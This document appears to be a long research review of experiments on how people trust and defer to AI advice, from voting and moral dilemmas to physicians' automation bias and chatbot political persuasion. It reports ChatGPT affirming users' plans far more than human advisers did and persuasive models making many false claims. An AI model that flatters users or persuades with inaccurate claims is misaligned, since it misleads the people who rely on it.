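Voters can check some civic facts quickly. A voter who goes to the wrong polling place on an assistant's advice finds out the same day. But nobody sees how the losing candidate would have governed, and an economic forecast may take years to test, by which time many other things have affected the economy. Jones and colleagues list political matters among those that "are never decisively resolved". On such questions, a voter is in the same position as the students in Experiment 2.

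The same voter may get plenty of feedback on an assistant's advice about other topics. Adam Johnson also used ChatGPT for meal planning, where a bad recipe is easy to notice. If trust earned this way carries over to politics, users could strongly trust an assistant on questions where they cannot check its answers. This is still speculation, because participants in these experiments moved only from one reasoning question to another.

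The percentages may be lower for politics. Jones and colleagues are unsure whether their results extend to subjects where people hold strong views tied to their identity. In all four experiments, the more confident people were in their first answer, the less often they changed it. A committed partisan choosing a senator probably resembles the confident participants, while someone who faces 61 candidates for governor, as Robert Siebelink did, is closer to the unsure ones. The researchers also did not pay participants for correct answers, and they measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so the effects might be smaller when people have more at stake or have had a week to think.

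### Trusted advice that did not change donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision that has no correct answer but involves real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some made it without any discussion. The researchers told everyone truthfully whom they would be talking to. The final sample of 572 includes the human advisers, which leaves about 140 decision-makers in each group.

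Participants rated ChatGPT far above the human advisers for trustworthiness, rationality and quality of advice. The gap in trustworthiness was 0.92 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen participant who had talked to ChatGPT would have given a higher rating than one who had talked to a human adviser about three times in four.

Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The evidence for no real difference is weak to moderate. For each pair of groups, the data were only about two to six times as likely if the groups did not really differ as if they did. A real effect of a few pounds is therefore still possible.

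ChatGPT's behaviour may explain the result. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT came to resemble the human advisers by accommodating the user's perspective. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

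*Tailored to you* (2026) summarises earlier work by Cheng and colleagues that also found AI advice more sycophantic than human advice. Maier and colleagues point out that most of the human advice in that comparison came from Reddit, where people like to argue. Their own study avoided this problem by using live conversations, and still found a large difference.

This accommodation makes it hard to tell how much authority ChatGPT had. If an adviser recommends roughly what someone already had in mind, the advice gives her no reason to change, however much she trusts the adviser. The donations are therefore compatible with ChatGPT having little authority, or having a great deal and not using it. A version that insisted on £97 would have been a better test. Agreement may also have produced some of the trust, since participants who found their adviser more sycophantic considered it less manipulative,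 whether it was a person or an AI.

### Advice on moral questions

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used advice that took a side. They asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Participants first read advice for or against the sacrifice. Some saw it with an argument and some without, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". The table shows how many then thought that pushing the stranger was right:

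| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, and neither the argument nor the source made a detectable difference. People who follow advice given without reasons cannot have been convinced by its reasons, so this looks like deference. But Krügel and colleagues doubt that ChatGPT's standing explains it, because participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than others rated the moral adviser's. They suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant and welcome any advice that lets them escape it. Their experiment, from May 2023, used a single dilemma and answers from ChatGPT's first weeks. By the time they wrote, ChatGPT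 had stopped taking sides on that dilemma.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. They looked for two signs of deference: whether advice was more persuasive when people thought well of the adviser, and whether a recommendation worked as well without reasons as with them.

The first sign was missing. In one study, participants trusted a human philosopher more than a language model but found the model's advice equally persuasive. In another, a real language model first gave participants either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice, and the quality of that advice did not affect how persuasive the model was afterwards. The second sign was present, since advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, though patently absurd reasons may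 have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues infer that people judge each answer as it comes and accept it if it seems good enough.

This is a weaker kind of deference than Miss Allcard's to her Mother Superior. People defer to the answer and hardly at all to the adviser, so the adviser's bad reputation does little to protect them, but an absurd argument can still put them on their guard. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the assistant's record made no difference when people received no feedback.

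Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found a different effect of giving reasons. They gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, and on most of them the advice went against the usual moral judgement. Some participants heard six actors, posing as fellow participants, all give the unusual answer. Others heard it from what they believed was an AI but was really recordings in a robotic voice. The AI influenced people considerably more when it added a sentence or two of justification, and its influence then came close to that of the six actors.

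The justifications may have influenced listeners by sounding expert rather than by giving them reasons. The recordings cited ethical theory, such as "the principle of double effect", which many listeners could not have assessed in the time available. A control with impressive but meaningless philosophy would help separate the two explanations. The study also pits one AI against six people, so it cannot show whether one AI has more influence than one person.

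*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, yet tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice.

### Advice that people follow at home

All these participants answered within minutes of hearing the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) waited two to three weeks before asking whether people had followed it. They had 2,302 people, representative of the British population, talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The share was slightly higher when the model had access to personal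 details about them (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%).

People were no more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% reported following even advice the researchers classed as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. The advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with the conversations about hobbies.

The 75.6% is a poor measure of authority, though. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so much of the figure may reflect easy suggestions or a wish to please the researchers. Nobody checked what participants had done, and someone already planning to see a doctor would count as having followed advice to see one. The study also had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show whether people follow an assistant more readily than a friend. Participants did follow advice more often if they had found it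 surprising, which suggests that some were not just doing what they had already planned.

### Trust ratings and changed decisions

In these experiments, how much participants said they trusted an adviser often didn't match how much its advice influenced them. Maier and colleagues' participants trusted the AI more than the human advisers but gave no more or less money. Landes and colleagues' participants trusted the AI less but found it just as persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, most students with the always-wrong assistant took its advice in the last conversation, although they rated it unreliable afterwards. Surveys of how much people trust AI therefore don't establish how much it influences them.

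Changed decisions are better evidence of influence, but they don't show whether authority caused it. To show that, an experiment has to keep the wording of the advice the same, vary only who seems to give it, and include a source with no standing, such as a coin toss or an anonymous stranger. Krügel and colleagues kept the wording the same and varied the apparent adviser, and found that ChatGPT and a moral adviser were about equally influential. Because they didn't include a source with no standing, this could mean that both have authority, or that people in a dilemma will follow almost any recommendation.

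English courts do not presume undue influence from trust alone. The experiments give some support to that caution, because people who trusted an adviser often did what they would have done anyway.

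## Automation bias among professionals who use AI

Unlike most participants in those experiments, a doctor who consults an AI system has trained for years in the subject and has to answer for the result. Yet experts made errors by following machines' advice long before chatbots existed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. Researchers studying computerised decision support in medicine took it up later.

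### Following bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Mosier and colleagues described automation bias as using a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning system reports a fire, although the temperature gauge is normal. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a pilot doesn't look at a fuel gauge that shows a leak because the warning light is off.

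Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributed these errors mainly to attention. They linked automation bias to complacency, which occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For a pilot who is navigating and talking to air traffic control, the obvious thing to leave unwatched is a system that worked on every previous flight. Usually this does no harm, so the pilot keeps doing it until the system fails.

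According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If they are right, knowing about the bias won't be enough for the supervisors covered by Article 14 of the EU AI Act. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate systems increase the bias, which leaves clinicians less able to notice the remaining errors.

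### Deference or saved effort

According to the attention account, people follow machines to save effort, and respect plays little part. Some evidence from medicine supports this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more when an AI's output is harder to check. In research on prescribing, people who looked up fewer drug references made more commission errors. The Atlanta voter who used ChatGPT's answer without checking it behaved similarly.

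Other findings look more like deference. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, reports that people question a system less once they perceive it as reliable at least 70% of the time. Citing a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt among other work, it adds that people who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. Both results make sense if people weigh the system's authority against their own. Some participants in prescribing studies opened the information that showed the system was wrong, then followed the system anyway. They made the effort to look, but may not have thought about what they saw.

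Trust and the effort of checking probably combine to produce automation bias. A busy doctor can't check everything, and she is most likely to skip the checks on a system she trusts.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether professionals rely on advice sensibly, because good advice raises the average even if people follow it blindly. Counting how often they abandon a correct decision for wrong advice is also an imperfect measure. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians did this in 6% of cases when advised by a computer, but that figure depends on how often the computer was wrong and how often the clinicians were initially right in those cases.

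Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates that count only the decisions in which reliance could change the outcome:

- Relative AI reliance: of the times a person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the times a person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who ignores all advice scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and someone who follows all of it scores the reverse. Someone who can always tell which answer is right scores 100% on both.

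Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates among 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then answers with citations. Each physician took 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

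Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The two rates were nearly equal:

- In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician switched in 110 of them, or 64.3%.
- In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician held firm in 31 of them, or 64.6%.

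Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were discriminating. They define automation bias demandingly: the first rate would be high and the second close to zero. Physicians gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one from CORA 17 times, which is only 2.3% of all decisions but more than a third of those in which this error was possible.

The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying every answer. This illustrates the track-record argument for pre-emption. But if the physicians had always recognised which of two conflicting answers was correct, they would have reached 94%, which is more than they could have achieved by deferring to CORA every time.

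### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The averages hide a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that didn't:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

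Physicians were more than twice as likely to accept good advice from CORA when a citation seemed to support it, but they also gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. They had some reason to rely on apparent support, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where at least two of three physicians saw a supporting citation, against 65.8% on the others. Such a citation is misleading when the passage covers the right disease and drug but lacks the fact needed to settle the question.

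The cells in the bottom row are small. If two more physicians had kept their answers, 34.8% would have become 43.5%. The margins of error are wide (17% to 53% with apparent support, 79% to 100% without), although they don't overlap. A more serious problem is that the support wasn't randomised. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already doubting their own answers may have judged the passages more generously. Difficult questions could also have made physicians less sure of themselves and worse at judging the passages. Chanda and colleagues say a future experiment should vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

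Little of this looks like deference to CORA's standing. The physicians had to rate every passage before they could answer again, so they had not skipped the check. The researchers had also removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so the prestige of those sources can't explain the result. Most of the physicians who gave way probably thought they had seen evidence. When they saw no evidence, CORA's wrong advice changed their answers in only 2 of 25 decisions, and its correct advice usually failed to persuade them too.

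Readers who don't open the sources can use a citation only as a sign of reliability. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which citations increased trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random.

### Trials with wrong advice

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference sources, or both. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

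According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. Doctors who were given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because only half of the cases had errors, the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

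Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but their trial had no group without AI. Doctors who received bad advice on a case also missed the good advice on it, so the gap combines both effects. Doctors working alone might have scored no better than 73.3%. The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make doctors immune, but it had no untrained group to test whether the training helped.

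Experience seems to reduce automation bias, but it does not always prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility much as four right answers did for the assistant in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, a high error rate. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was a simulation that gave a category without a fluent explanation.

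Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found much stronger resistance to AI errors. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with an AI that was wrong on about one image in five. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation, sometimes written by a language model. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation.

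But without AI, these physicians named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few correct answers that the AI could lead them to abandon. By a rough calculation, only a few dozen decisions in the experiment would count towards relative self-reliance. A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, is better evidence that expertise protects people.

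Xu and colleagues also randomised whether physicians made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. When a language model provided explanations, the share of "fully deferential" physicians, those who misdiagnosed every image that the AI got wrong, was 19 points higher if the AI's diagnosis came first. This measure also counts physicians who would have misdiagnosed those images anyway, and the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy.

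These trials show that trained people adopt errors from a machine. None of them gave doctors the same wrong advice under a colleague's name, so they don't show whether the doctors would have resisted it from a respected human.

### Good advice that doctors left out

Professionals also reject advice they should take. In *First, do NOHARM* (2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases that would normally go to a specialist. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to one of the strongest language models then available, and two with any tools they liked. Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but their plans were still worse than those of many AI systems working alone.

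The chat records suggest why. Physicians who used the AI exchanged messages with it fewer than two times per case on average, and they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI's. Some physicians with access never used it. Any authority the assistant had over these physicians was far from overwhelming.

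A trial with real patients also found little sign of blind adoption. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart hardly better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results suggest that physicians didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but they are weaker evidence about the rare cases that matter most for automation bias, in which the chatbot is wrong and the physician would have been right.

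### From doctors to voters

Both reliance rates can be measured only when a question has a right answer. They apply to a voter who misremembers how a senator voted on a border bill and asks an assistant to check. But suppose a voter asks an assistant whether climate policy should take precedence over growth, then changes her mind. A researcher can record the change but cannot tell whether she relied on the assistant too much or too little, because nobody can establish that she was wrong at first and the assistant was right.

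On factual questions, the medical studies suggest that voters are more exposed than doctors. Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. Xu and colleagues saw this among 623 laypeople who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. A correct prediction raised their accuracy by 8.6 points on its own and by 13.4 points with a language model's explanation, while a wrong prediction lowered it by 14.6 and 21.1 points respectively. The misleading explanations applied real criteria, such as an irregular border, to images in which the feature was only partly present or unclear, and rarely invented anything. An assistant could mislead a voter in the same way by citing a candidate's real vote on a bill as proof of a position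 that the vote doesn't establish.

Doctors also tended to defer less when they formed a view before seeing the AI's. A voter who asks an assistant about the candidates before forming an opinion of them is like the doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first. A firm view would give her some protection from bad advice, but it could also lead her to dismiss a correction she needs.

These results could overstate or understate how much people defer to AI on questions of value. The doctors knew that each case had a correct answer and that the machine might have found it. A voter deciding what she cares about does not have that reason to defer, but she also lacks the feedback that can show a doctor the machine was wrong.

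Omission errors may carry over more easily because they don't depend on anyone accepting a recommendation. Omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested. An incomplete treatment plan looks just like a complete one, so even a trained physician has to think of the missing test herself. Likewise, a voter can check every sentence of an assistant's comparison of two candidates, find all of it accurate, and never learn that a third candidate was closer to her views.

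## Whether AI persuades on politics through its standing or its arguments

Most of the physicians who gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one had seen a citation that seemed to support the wrong answer, so they may have been following the evidence rather than the machine. The same uncertainty arises when an assistant changes someone's mind about politics. If a chatbot turns a voter against rent control by giving her good reasons, it has convinced her judgement, unlike the persuasion described in *Odorizzi*, and the comparison with undue influence is weak. If she would have dismissed the same reasons from a stranger, the chatbot's standing helped persuade her, and her position is closer to Miss Allcard's.

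To separate the effect of an AI's standing from the effect of its arguments, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only their apparent source. If an argument moves readers by ten points under an expert's name and by four under a stranger's, the expert's standing accounts for the six-point difference. In a live conversation the words can't stay the same, because a chatbot replies to whatever each person types, so researchers give the model the same instructions and change only who participants are told they are talking to.

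### Facts as the most persuasive ingredient

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied many features of political chatbots, but not who people thought they were talking to. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

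Talking with GPT-4o changed minds 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also gave the models different strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 percentage points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a sympathetic exchange of experiences. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions.

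Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

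In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) had GPT-4 argue with 1,297 people about conspiracy theories under eight sets of conditions. The conversations reduced belief even when participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, but had no effect when the model tried to persuade them without counterevidence. Any standing GPT-4 had was therefore not enough by itself to change their beliefs.

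In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, by contrast, ChatGPT's advice was as persuasive without an argument as with one. The difference may be how settled people's views were. Someone facing an unpleasant dilemma may welcome any answer, while someone who believes a conspiracy theory needs a reason to give it up. A voter who has never heard of a ballot measure is more like the person facing the dilemma, so a recommendation alone might persuade her.

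### The same chatbot under different labels

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or some other belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. There was no significant difference between participants who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to an "expert".

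One statistic makes this result look more decisive than it is. The data were about 518,000 times as likely under a simple model that ignored the label as under a fuller model that included it. But the fuller model also included the chatbot's conversational style and all the possible interactions between these factors, and the calculation penalises every term that adds nothing, so only part of the ratio concerns the label. Among participants whose chatbot was labelled an "expert", 21% suspected it was an AI, although excluding them did not change the result.

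Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuades through its ability to assemble facts, not through how trustworthy or impartial people think it is. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the "AI" label had no special advantage over the "expert" label. Both labels carry authority, so the results would look the same if people deferred heavily to both. The experiment therefore cannot show whether expertise matters.

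Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Influence?*, also tested a label that carried no authority. Their 1,690 American participants each held a false or unsupported belief, such as that there was widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Everyone who had a conversation talked to ChatGPT-4o, but it was labeled as ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. The expert label reduced people's certainty significantly more than the fellow respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not.

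*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) suggests that the content may matter more than who seems to deliver it. The result for the ChatGPT label fits this, but the expert label made a similar conversation more persuasive.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, avoided the problem of changing conversations by using written messages. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages were labeled as coming from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or had no label. On average the messages moved people by 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96, so the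 AI label is unlikely to have added more than about a fifth of the total effect.

This is the cleanest evidence that arguments can persuade without a famous name behind them. Still, the unlabeled messages could have had some standing because they appeared in a university's survey, and people may assume that researchers won't feed them falsehoods. Few people had strong views on the policies, either.

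On a more personal subject, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a large effect of labelling a chatbot as human or AI. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that had the same instructions under either label. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points if they thought they were talking to an AI and by nearly twice as much if they thought they were talking to a human. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the choice among these made no difference. None was a medical expert, so medical expertise can't explain the gap.

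Participants rated the "human" as more neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. But they gave these ratings after the debate, when people who had changed their minds might have rated their partner more favorably as a result. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but excluded nobody from the AI group for a similar reason. The 87 resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more suspicious in general.

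An AI label did not make an argument significantly more persuasive than a human label in any of these four experiments. The participants apparently did not treat AI as a special authority, although the source sometimes mattered to them.

### Warning people that ChatGPT leans the other way

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, kept the name ChatGPT but challenged its neutrality. Each of their 2,144 American participants held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed that belief for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them without deception.

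Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no message and a quarter read that AI systems may be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added true but selective facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of Altman with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (margin of error 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and both partisan warnings reduced it significantly more than the general message about bias did. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% of those given no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest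 warning.

The model's instructions were the same in every group, so the 28% reduction shows that persuasion depended partly on what people thought of the source. The reduction may understate that dependence, because about a fifth of participants could not correctly recall afterwards which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. The warning also left ChatGPT's reputation for knowledge mostly intact, and people can think an economist is partisan and still believe her figures. In addition, the researchers chose people who agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have agreed less when asked again even without a conversation. If so, the true persuasive effect was smaller than 1.20 points, and the warning removed more than 28% of it.

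But 72% of the change remained among people who had just read that ChatGPT favoured their opponents. That is hard to explain if its arguments worked only because people thought it was neutral. In the transcripts, participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, with little sign that they dismissed the model or lost interest. Some of the 28% reduction may therefore have come from the warning prompting partisans to look for counterarguments, rather than from people deferring less.

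Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a larger reduction, of 48%, from a warning that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may select their facts. The warning did not significantly lower participants' general trust in AI. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports the reverse pattern in two experiments with 1,223 people, where a message designed to lower trust in AI did so but did not significantly weaken the influence of a misleading article. Perhaps people's general opinion of AI matters less than whether they suspect the particular source of having an agenda.

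### Short verdicts and bad arguments

If standing matters, its effect should be easiest to see when a source gives few reasons or bad ones. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Others saw labels from Ground News, which classifies the political bias of news sources. The rest saw either those labels reversed or nothing.

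Participants who saw ChatGPT's verdicts rated headlines highest when it called them accurate and lowest when it called them inaccurate. A short verdict contains little argument, so this looks like deference. However, the headlines that ChatGPT called accurate may have seemed more plausible anyway. The researchers reversed the Ground News labels to check for such effects, but did not reverse ChatGPT's verdicts.

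The paper's title also overstates the result. Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings more than ChatGPT's verdicts did, and ChatGPT had the larger effect only on people's willingness to share the headlines. ChatGPT's main advantage was that it influenced people across the political spectrum, whereas Ground News was much less persuasive to conservatives.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested bad arguments. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved Nepalese lives, so people should stick to the tradition. Five groups read the same comments under different labels. The table shows how logical they found the fallacious ones, on a scale from 1 to 5:

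| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy scored about the same under every label. Participants who thought a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically. So a label can make people more lenient towards a bad argument, but an AI label did not. The researchers avoided political topics and had just explained fallacies to participants. A voter who asks an assistant about a candidate is not usually looking for errors of logic, and might be less careful.

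### More claims than anyone can check

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models still shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

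The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, being an AI made no detectable difference.

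These results suggest that AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it gives, but slowing the models changed other things too. Participants found the slower models more human-like and their arguments weaker, so they may also have considered these models less expert.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, or that a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. They also suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, the content itself gives the partner standing, because a partner who can produce 37 facts in a quarter of an hour seems to know the subject.

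Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI models' effect had not faded faster than the humans', so this result gives no sign that people had thought less about what the AI told them.

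### Facts that people take on trust

Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that landlords took 15% of their flats off the market after a certain city introduced rent control. She can judge whether that would be a good reason to oppose rent control, but she can't tell from the conversation whether it is true. If the claim persuades her, it does so only because she trusts the chatbot to know the figure and not make it up.

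A simple formula shows how the two combine:

persuasive effect of a claim = *v* × *q*

Here *v* is how far the claim would move her if she were certain it was true, and *q* is how likely she thinks it is to be true, given who said it. If the rent control figure would move her 2 points when she is certain of it, but she thinks it is only 90% likely to be true, it moves her 1.8 points. If a warning about bias lowers *q* to 65%, the figure moves her 1.3 points, 28% less, the same reduction DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

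The formula also fits results that seem to show that only content matters. Without evidence, *v* is zero, so an assistant's standing has no effect, as in the arm of *Just the facts* without counterevidence. If people consider an AI and an expert equally reliable, *q* is the same for both, so changing the label makes no difference, as in Boissin and colleagues' experiment. Because *q* and *v* multiply, it is often impossible to say how much of the persuasion came from each, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area comes from its length.

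The formula predicts that even excellent-sounding facts will stop persuading people if their source loses nearly all its credibility. Jones and colleagues came close to testing this when they used feedback to teach students that an assistant was always wrong. This made the assistant much less persuasive, though only on reasoning questions.

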